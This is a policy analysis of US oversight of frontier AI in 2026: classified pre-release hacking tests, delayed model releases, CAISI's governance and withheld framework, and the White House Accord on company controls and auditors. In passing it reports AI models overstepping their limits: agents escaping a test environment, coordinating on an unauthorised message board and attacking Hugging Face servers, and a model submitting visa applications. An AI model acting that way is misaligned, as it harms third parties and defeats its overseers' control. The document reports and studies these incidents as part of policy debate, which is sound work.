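During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, who might have to stop using their newest model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would reduce the risk of a model causing harm inside the company before release, which most testing arrangements ignore. It would also hinder a developer that relies on its best model to write code and run research, giving it another reason not to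 volunteer.

Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the rules and sent joint comments, and that the White House accepted their request to continue A/B testing during development without interference. In an A/B test, a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. Depending on the details, some customers could use a version of a model before the government had finished assessing it.

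Smaller companies had no such opportunity. People in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they did not know enough about the framework.

There is little public evidence that the framework is in use. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that many conversations were under way with frontier model companies. He did not name the companies or disclose whether any had provided an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know. The White House has since declined to hand over key documents about the framework. The NSA may have designated models without announcing it, since the order does not require an announcement.

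### Releases that the government delayed or interrupted

The government changed two releases in June 2026, while officials were still writing the framework. There is no public evidence that the classified benchmark played a part in either case.

The first involved Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the commerce secretary told Anthropic by letter to stop exporting both models and to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them. The letter cited a fear that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, according to a Reuters account relayed in Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

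The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the government knew how to bypass a safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws. If Anthropic was right, the government acted on a finding about safeguards, which Executive Order 14409's benchmark does not measure. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument was self-interested but reasonable, since skilled testers can usually find some way past a model's safeguards.

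The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after two weeks of work with Anthropic, which began to restore Fable 5 the next day. The department wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The government had therefore required a licence for two named models within days of an order that disclaimed licensing. The requirement came from export law and did not breach the order's text, but it explains why critics such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, refer to a "de facto licensing regime". The agencies were also poorly coordinated. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute, Defense One reported.

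The second case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. After OpenAI showed federal agencies what the models could do, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI announced a limited preview on 26 June and released the models publicly in July.

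Accounts of the government's role in the preview differ. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and described a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government who the partners were. The government would have much more power if it chose the partners than if it was only told who they were. The memo is probably the better guide because it was written for staff. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

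GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of the government delaying a public release. The stated reason was that officials wanted to test the security of new models before wider release, and nobody has disclosed a bad result that prompted the delay. The Anthropic case is closer to a release reversed because of a technical finding, but nobody has published who made the finding or how.

Companies have also decided for themselves to hold back models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April because of its own hacking results. In September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A high score on the government's hacking benchmark could have drawn official attention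 to the model, but the benchmark was not designed to detect the alignment problem that stopped its release.

### Who checks the NSA's standard

The Federation of American Scientists made the most detailed criticism of the order's design on 9 October. It objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

The order's text only partly supports this. Three departments share responsibility for the benchmark, and the director must consult other officials before deciding. Many regulators, including the agency that approves medicines, also write the standards they apply. But they usually publish their criteria and keep records that a court can review, as Tech Policy Press points out in a comparison with drug approvals and vehicle safety. The NSA's test has neither safeguard, and the officials the director consults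 may not have the skills or time to check the work.

Mistakes are likely enough to make this a serious concern. Outsiders know about the misconfigured range and the cheating in the British institute's hacking tests only because the institute reported them. A classified test could contain similar faults for years without outsiders knowing.

The NSA also has a stake in the outcome because it uses these models. It has been trying out a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to a New York Times report cited by Defense One. A low threshold would make more models eligible for early access. This need not distort the agency's judgement, since it also needs to know which models threaten the American networks it defends, and Kosiba has said openly that the NSA wants access to every model, covered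 or not. Still, the NSA's stake makes an outside check more valuable than it would be if the agency only tested the models.

The federation's first proposal is that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have secure facilities and experience with both AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal use.

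The centres are less independent of the government, because they work under Defense Department contracts and the NSA belongs to that department. They could catch a technical error, but might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold was wrong. Assessors who also reported to Congress or an inspector general would be a stronger check.

The federation concedes that another layer of assessment takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and secure buildings. The argument is more convincing for reviewing the benchmark than for reviewing individual models. Experts could check the tasks, scoring and threshold once or twice a year without delaying any release. If they also had to review each model, a one-week review would take up almost a quarter of the 30 days.

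The government has a good security reason to keep the test itself secret, but that reason applies mainly to the tasks and answers. Published tasks could help attackers judge and improve their own systems, and might reveal hacking methods that only the NSA knows about. CAISI keeps its PortBench tasks private but publishes the scores, and OpenAI publicly describes what it considers a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The government could likewise publish the length of each step, a way to appeal and a general description of the threshold without helping attackers much.

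The case for secrecy is weakest for the choice of trusted partners. The federation's second proposal is that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A criterion might be that an applicant runs a power grid or maintains software that millions of computers use. Early access lets a partner repair its systems before attackers get a similar model, and may also give it a commercial lead. Without published criteria, a bank or utility that officials leave out cannot tell whether it failed a security requirement or was never considered.

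## Who directs the testers and who sees the results

CAISI is an office of the Commerce Department, but two White House officials reportedly took a growing role in running it during 2026. One of them, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, was reportedly also one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews. His office later refused to release the text of the August framework. The public therefore has little way to judge whether the testers' findings are sound or whether officials act on them.

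### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI's director normally reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Arvind Raman has held both director posts since July 2026, so he reports directly to Lutnick. No statute protects the centre from the secretary, although an Associated Press account carried by ABC News calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Lutnick changed the centre's name and purpose with a press statement.

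The reported changes to this chain have a weaker basis than the formal structure, as the table shows.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| CAISI belongs to NIST, and NIST's director is its acting head | Official |
| In about April 2026 Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage CAISI | An unnamed senior Commerce official, in The Information, October 2026 |
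| The administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House | An unnamed White House official, in the same report |
| CAISI officials recently received a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials, in the Associated Press, November 2026 |
| President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence | Official |

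Reuters relayed The Information's report on 12 October but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The two officials behind the report had different interests. The Commerce official described an invitation from Lutnick, which makes the arrangement look like the department's own choice, while the White House official blamed coordination problems with the department. But their accounts are compatible, and the Associated Press heard something similar from two other people a month later. The White House therefore probably now supervises CAISI to some degree, although the Associated Press did not name the office involved or report whether the three officials had moved.

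If the invitation was made in April, it came the same month the White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns as director. A White House that helped manage the centre would have had a clear opportunity to object to the department's choice of director. The planned move would also be large for CAISI. Its budget supports perhaps 16 to 28 people, so three senior officials could be most of its leadership.

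An informal arrangement leaves responsibility unclear. Congress funds CAISI through NIST, so the Commerce Department presumably still controls its budget and staff positions. But if Cairncross wanted to delay a test and Raman wanted to go ahead, there is no published rule for who should prevail.

Cairncross also has a formal advisory role in the separate testing route under Executive Order 14409, so if the reports about CAISI are right, he is involved in both routes.

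### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026, days after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names two leaders, Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Ruberry lists the vice president, the defense secretary, the treasury secretary and David Sacks as the other members. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) instead counts four leaders.

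Ruberry's list includes the treasury and defense secretaries, who both have formal duties under Executive Order 14409. It does not include the commerce secretary, Kratsios or Cairncross. Going by that list, the security agencies' testing route is better represented on the force than CAISI's.

The president said the force would coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, but did not say what powers it would have or who would oversee it. Its one definite task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027. In November the White House told the Associated Press that the president had formally established the force and had also asked a separate council of science and technology advisers to report on risks.

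None of these statements puts CAISI under the force. Clayton could influence CAISI by coordinating the officials who supervise it, but nothing public gives Clayton authority to direct a test or decide what CAISI publishes.

### The dispute over independence

Critics of the closer tie to the White House told the Associated Press that officials might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons. They also feared that someone could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to carry out policy on such powerful technology.

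Political pressure could also make findings harsher. The administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk during a quarrel over military use of its models, and an official who wanted to punish a company might welcome an alarming test result. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies and using regulation to play them off against one another. The nonprofit is suing the government over the August framework, so it has a side in the dispute. Still, a company in Anthropic's position would have reason to want testers who did not answer to the White House.

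Supporters of the change expect better coordination, more prominence and perhaps more money. Some evidence supports the coordination argument. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, parts of the NSA lost access to a model they were using. Some officials also thought Executive Order 14409 gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to The Wall Street Journal. Regular contact with Kratsios and Cairncross could also make them more likely to act on CAISI's results, which are of little use if senior officials ignore them.

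The argument about money is weaker. Months before the reported move, the administration had already asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding to $27 million through NIST's normal budget request. Congress decides the amount, and some members may be less willing to fund a centre they regard as an arm of the White House.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. The Associated Press reported fears about what might happen but gave no example. This is limited reassurance, because outsiders have almost no published findings on current American models to check for changes. The most serious intervention on record is the reported instruction to stop publishing.

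CAISI was always under political control, so the move mainly changes which politicians could interfere. The federal agency that crash-tests cars, which the Associated Press offers as a comparison, is also under political control because it sits in a cabinet department. But it publishes its crash data, so a manufacturer or a safety group can challenge a suspicious result. CAISI used a similar protection when it chose its overall set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, since an official who later wanted to drop an awkward result would have had to explain the gap. If CAISI made the same commitment for American models and gave its original findings to an inspector general, it could work closely with the White House and still have some defence against pressure.

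### The pause in public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies implemented the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified Cairncross as among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its results within the government. When asked, a White House spokeswoman did not address the instruction but described the president's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort".

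The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The pause may therefore have come partly from a contest over which office speaks for the government on AI risk. It may also have had a more ordinary purpose, since officials designing a classified hacking test could reasonably have wanted to check that CAISI's reports did not reveal too much about it.

That second explanation became less convincing over time. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but in November the Associated Press still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports on how safely certain systems performed had suddenly stopped, according to the Associated Press, which did not name the members or report an answer. Representative Ro Khanna also wrote to the commerce secretary in August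 about CAISI's leadership.

Some work continued during the halt. CAISI and the British institute published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. CAISI also assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, no earlier than August, when the model came out. NIST has continued to issue guidance on testing methods. The halt probably applied mainly to American models, or to reviews that developers had agreed to before release.

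If so, the instruction changed less than the headlines implied. Every evaluation on NIST's list since June 2025 has been of a Chinese model, so detailed public reports on American models had stopped a year before the reported instruction. But CAISI could previously have published such a report whenever it and the developer agreed to. The government now describes the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail but does not publish what it knows about those of American models. Foreign governments may therefore trust its evaluations of Chinese models less, even where the work is good.

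### The unpublished framework

Three people familiar with the discussions confirmed to Axios that the White House had decided not to publish the August framework either. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) noted that companies saw the text at the 4 August meeting, before they had to decide whether to take part.

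More than two dozen organisations on the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Rocco, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, objected that the decision to keep the framework secret came shortly after hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, when the public had particular reason to ask what standards the companies had to meet.

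A White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but told Axios "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This position is reasonable for many government documents, but harder to defend for rules that affect which companies get early access to powerful models, especially when the government has shown them to some companies and not their competitors.

### The records lawsuit

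On 7 August Protect Democracy requested records under the Freedom of Information Act from Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director, Kratsios's science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports. The group wanted the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies taking part. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July.

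Cairncross's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order faster processing of its request. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the records would soon lose much of their value, because each new model could pass through the review before the public had seen the rules, and because California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal ones contained.

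The first release came within two weeks, but officials had blacked out almost all of its 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Kratsios's involvement was expected, because the order required the agencies to consult him as the president's science adviser.

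After the two sides narrowed the request, Cairncross's office answered on 30 October for all four agencies. It had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to provide.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates | Grounds claimed |
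|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; protection under another law; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; protection under another law; confidential business information |

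The index is more informative than the 132 pages. The 28 messages, all emails except one Commerce Department letter, told AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared to receive a covered model before release. Officials drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to Cairncross's office. This suggests that companies proposed partners and the government approved them, rather than only being told their names.

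The messages may also help establish what happened with GPT-5.6. The earliest is dated one day before OpenAI announced its limited preview, and the description fits Sam Altman's reported memo about the government approving access customer by customer. But the index does not name the companies, and some messages could concern Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government also temporarily restricted to trusted partners in June. The latest message is dated 17 September, more than six weeks after officials completed the framework. It is the best public evidence that the government kept approving early access after the summer.

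The government named the draft order as its record on legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. A draft of a president's order is weak evidence that Congress authorised either one. A voluntary programme may not need much legal authority, but the question matters more if companies feel unable to refuse.

A court could well accept the claim for withholding the customer lists, which are ordinary confidential business information. The national security claim for the framework is more surprising, because that exemption covers only classified information and the White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Officials had also gone through it with staff from several companies, which would be unusual for a classified document unless everyone present had a clearance. The White House official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified all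 or part of the text later.

The "other law" is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects information that companies share with the government about threats and defences, so it is not obvious why it would cover rules that officials wrote themselves. Courts tend to reject the privilege for internal deliberation once an agency has adopted a document as its policy. The government has a better chance with the privilege for presidential communications, which can protect final documents as well as drafts.

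The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The refusal may not have broken that agreement, because the schedule Protect Democracy proposed in its court filing allowed the government either to produce the records or to justify withholding them. By early December there was no publicly known ruling on the government's claims and no further release.

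### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The government holds several kinds of information, with different risks, though much of the argument treats secrecy as a single choice. Protect Democracy recognises this in its *Complaint* (2026), which expressly leaves out the classified benchmarks and thresholds and seeks only the framework's procedures, terms, participants and criteria for access.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions and answers, since publishing them would spoil the test and might reveal secret hacking methods. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions. The government could partly make up for this by letting cleared specialists inspect the full test and by publishing questions it no longer uses.

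Details of a successful attack are dangerous until the underlying flaw is fixed. After that, publishing them helps other organisations look for similar weaknesses. It is therefore usually enough to delay publication until the fix, as OpenAI did with the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. The exception is an attack that relies on a weakness many organisations cannot repair, such as one in old industrial equipment.

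Publishing an exact threshold would show a foreign intelligence service roughly what level of hacking ability the US government finds alarming. A developer might also try to keep a model's measured score just below it. Both problems are smaller while the tasks stay secret, because outsiders cannot calculate a score on them. But without any description of the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it is so high that dangerous models escape review, or so low that almost every new release is subject to review.

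Methods include the tools a model had, its computing budget and the number of attempts. An adversary might learn from them how to get more out of a model, but much of this knowledge is already public in NIST's draft guidance and the British institute's free software. Outsiders need the methods to judge how much a result shows. Suppose the government announced that a model had failed to take over a test network. If it failed in all of three independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 71% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). With thirty failed attempts, the upper limit would fall to 12%.

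A summary result would show an adversary which model was most worth stealing or misusing, though developers often advertise much the same information when they release a model. Before release, a result can also reveal a company's plans and affect investors. According to the complaint, two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing very large stock offerings. Publishing results on the day of release would avoid most of that problem. If officials never publish them, customers have to rely on the developer's account of its own product, and Congress cannot tell whether the testing finds anything.

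The British institute publishes much more detail about its tests than CAISI does. Its report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gave the number of attempts, success rates, times and costs, and the institute has been open about faults in its own tests. An attacker could not learn how to break into a company from any of this. CAISI has published nothing comparable on either Astra model.

The British practice also suggests that publication would not drive companies away. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, even though the institute had already reported in detail on American models. The comparison has limits, since the institute does not publish everything it learns and may agree some terms with developers in advance. But it does release both results and methods, even though it is a government body with secrets to protect.

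OpenAI was fairly open about a serious failure in one of its internal tests. In July 2026, models escaped the test environment and gained access to servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the complaint, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, released an analysis based on about 1,300 records of the agents' work. It described roughly 1,200 agents coordinating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them taking part in the attack. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on such failures cannot know whether the government's framework tests for them or whether their proposed fixes conflict with its requirements.

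The case for secrecy is weakest for procedures, such as deadlines, appeals and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Other parts of the framework may be sensitive. Axios reported that it was supposed to set rules on cybersecurity and insider threats, and details of where the government keeps an unreleased model and who can log in to it could help someone steal it. Officials could black out those passages, but Cairncross's office concluded that it could not reasonably release any part of the seven pages.

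Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. An attacker could use the list to target a partner and reach the model, or to find important organisations that are missing from it and may not have repaired their systems. But Anthropic publicly named some of its Project Glasswing partners in April, so at least one developer thought the risk acceptable. Keeping the names secret makes favouritism harder to detect, because competitors cannot see who received an advantage. It also prevents a partner's customers from finding out whether it has early access.

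Congress could examine the classified material without making it public, since its intelligence committees regularly review secret programmes in closed session. Protect Democracy's complaint alleges that, as of 1 September, Congress had not seen even the framework's unclassified rules.

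## The White House Accord: company safety teams and outside auditors

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Unlike the August framework, the Accord is public, and its terms fit on one page. The companies agreed to control the risks of their own models and to hire outsiders to check those controls. The Accord does not give the government access to the models or any part in testing them.

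### The four commitments

The text, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out what it calls four layers of controls and audits. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to:

- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways
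- give an internal team the power to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that staff fix any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended
- appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all these groups and make sure the company fixes what they find.

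The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering this.

Large public companies check their accounts in much the same way. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm gives its opinion, and a board committee oversees the process. Directors and auditors know this model, but accountants have had decades to agree on what sound accounts look like.

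The first commitment covers how models behave inside the companies that build them, which the government's own tests largely leave out. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the wording on unintended access follows incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. In Anthropic's four cases, a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. An auditor who checked how the company isolates its tests might have caught that mistake. The hacking test under Executive Order 14409 would have measured only how much damage the models could do.

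The second commitment depends on how much power the internal team has, because executives can overrule a safety team that finds a problem. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the Accord, the team reports to the board committee, which could help if the directors receive its reports without executives editing them first.

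### The six signatories and the companies that did not sign

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Later accounts list SpaceX in place of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The committee that oversees xAI's models will therefore presumably come from SpaceX's board, which also supervises a rocket and satellite business.

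Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both had joined Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI in the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration announced in 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Those commitments already included some testing by independent experts before release. The Accord mainly adds the audit of company controls and the role of the board.

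The Accord and CAISI's testing agreements cover different sets of companies. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are in both, and Amazon is in neither, as far as is publicly known.

Stan also relays reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord at a state dinner for Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted it. If they are right, the head of one company wrote the rules for all six, which would help explain why Basu found the accord "deliberately light-touch".

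### The dates agreed on 3 December

The September text contained no deadlines. On 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines, which the White House published that evening. The dates in the table come from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

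| Commitment | Date | What the published terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Companies announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | The full list of risks the controls must cover |
| Internal team | Companies form it by 31 December 2026 | Its size, its budget and whether it can stop a release |
| Outside auditor | Companies hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, when the audit must finish and who sees the report |
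| Independent board committee | Companies aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds that the company has not complied |

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will check. An early start gives the auditor time to learn how the company works. But the company may be tempted to ask the auditor for help writing the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

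The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the minimum standards are due. Their first meetings will therefore probably be about plans, because there will have been little time to see whether the controls work. Holding these meetings is also only an aim, unlike hiring an auditor.

The list of risks matters because an auditor can hardly fault a company for lacking a control that nobody required. The Accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. CAISI's remit under the AI Action Plan also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and a company could reasonably read the Accord as either including or excluding them.

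### How an audit differs from a government test

An auditor checks a company's controls against a standard, whereas a tester measures what the model does. A company that guards a very dangerous model well can therefore pass an audit that a company with a harmless model would fail.

Suppose a company's software flags suspicious actions by its models, and staff are supposed to review every alert. An auditor picks 60 of the past year's alerts at random and finds that staff reviewed them all. This is good evidence that staff usually review alerts, although the true share they neglect could still be as high as 6% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). The audit doesn't cover misbehaviour that never raised an alert. To measure how often the software misses misbehaviour, a tester would have to make a model misbehave in a controlled setting and count how often the software flags it.

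CAISI's testing and outside audits can support each other. CAISI might find that a new model is good enough at hacking to defeat the controls its developer relies on. An auditor with access to company records could confirm that the model CAISI tested was the one customers received.

It is unclear which kind of work the companies have agreed to buy. The September text provides for an assessment of controls by an "auditor or evaluator", so either an accounting-style firm or a testing company such as Irregular might qualify. The December statement mentions only an auditor, and describes the job of the internal team and the auditor as "to monitor model safety". That sounds more like continuous supervision than a periodic audit, though the wording may just be loose.

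### What a credible audit needs

An audit is credible if the auditor has a standard to apply, independence from the client, enough access and the right skills, and if the report reaches someone who can act on it. An agreement can easily omit these conditions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that the outside audits in OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules also depended on conditions the proposal did not spell out.

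The Accord's weakest point is the standard that auditors apply. They must assess whether controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company that requires staff to review its models' activity once a week can pass the audit by following that rule. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of the British institute's test network took only about five hours, so a weekly review could find a break-in days too late. The minimum standards due in January could solve this if all six companies adopt the same demanding ones. However, the White House calls them "internal" standards, which suggests that each company may write its own.

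The most detailed public criticism of the Accord so far concerns assessors' independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help a company design its controls and then review them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start and to have their work independently reviewed. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain from strict entry requirements, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the Accord.

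Under the Accord, the companies choose their auditors and presumably pay them. This is also normal in financial auditing, but US law bars the auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the same client, and regulators inspect their work. AI auditors have no comparable regulator. They also have very few customers as large as these companies, so a small specialist firm could depend on one developer for much of its income and be reluctant to risk losing the contract by writing a harsh report.

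An auditor of controls needs different access from a tester. The auditor needs prompts and model weights less than incident records, monitoring logs, security settings, and interviews with the staff who decide whether a model is safe to use. Some AI auditing researchers argue that auditors should examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, because a review of a single product misses these. The Accord's wording is broad enough to allow this, since it covers training as well as deployment, but it does not oblige a company to open any particular record.

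Few firms have all the necessary skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Desai thinks both are necessary and that neither kind of experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The six companies may hire teams from more than one firm, and they have only four weeks from the December meeting to do it.

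Some auditors have begun to combine the two kinds of work. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the company AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, a common examination of how a business protects its customers' data, with technical tests of AI agents that the assessors repeat every quarter. The service is a useful start, but a frontier developer can release a new model in less than a quarter.

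The Accord does better on who receives the findings, because they go to the company's directors, who can order an executive to delay a product or spend more on security. An outside evaluator cannot do this. But directors also answer to shareholders, and a delay can be expensive. The published terms do not require a company to send the report to CAISI or publish a summary, so a board could accept a serious weakness without anyone outside the company finding out.

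A short public summary would fix much of this without exposing security details. It could name the auditor, list the controls examined and those left out, and give the number of serious problems still unresolved. Researchers have also proposed a scale of assurance levels that would show how much an audit of a given depth can establish. Customers could then tell a two-week review of documents from a long investigation with full access.

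### The October request for incident reports

The Accord does not require companies to tell the government when something goes wrong. In October, the new Super Intelligence Force took its first action, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A State Department spokesman linked the directive to an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications.

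The message was blunter than the Accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it included the warning "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Gold called the message a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But President Trump had not said what powers the task force had, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that kept quiet.

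Incident reports can show the government problems that tests and audits miss, because they describe what has already happened under real conditions. A test covers the situations its designers thought of, and an audit usually looks at a sample of past records. If several companies reported the same kind of failure, which each alone might see as an odd accident, officials could warn the others.

A useful reporting system has to define what counts as an incident. "Rogue behaviour" could mean a break-in at another company or an agent that fills in the wrong form. Officials with a small staff will struggle to find the serious cases if companies report every small mistake, but companies left to decide what is serious will probably report too little. The system also needs a deadline. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days to report a critical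 safety incident to the state, though its definition is narrow and might not cover a false visa application.

Companies also need some assurance that an honest report will not be used mainly to punish them. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over its models' attack on Hugging Face, as Duball notes, and in June the government restricted two Anthropic models within days of their release. A company lawyer could conclude from either case that reporting late and saying little is safer. Other industries have dealt with this by protecting people who report mistakes promptly while penalising those who hide them. None of the five commitments the White House announced in December concerns incident reports.

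### The case for self-regulation

President Trump argues that the companies should police themselves because frontier models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. This argument has some merit, since the developers' own engineers know where their controls are weak, and companies that meet regularly can revise a standard much faster than Congress can amend a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus had been hard to reach, according to Duball. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also supported working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

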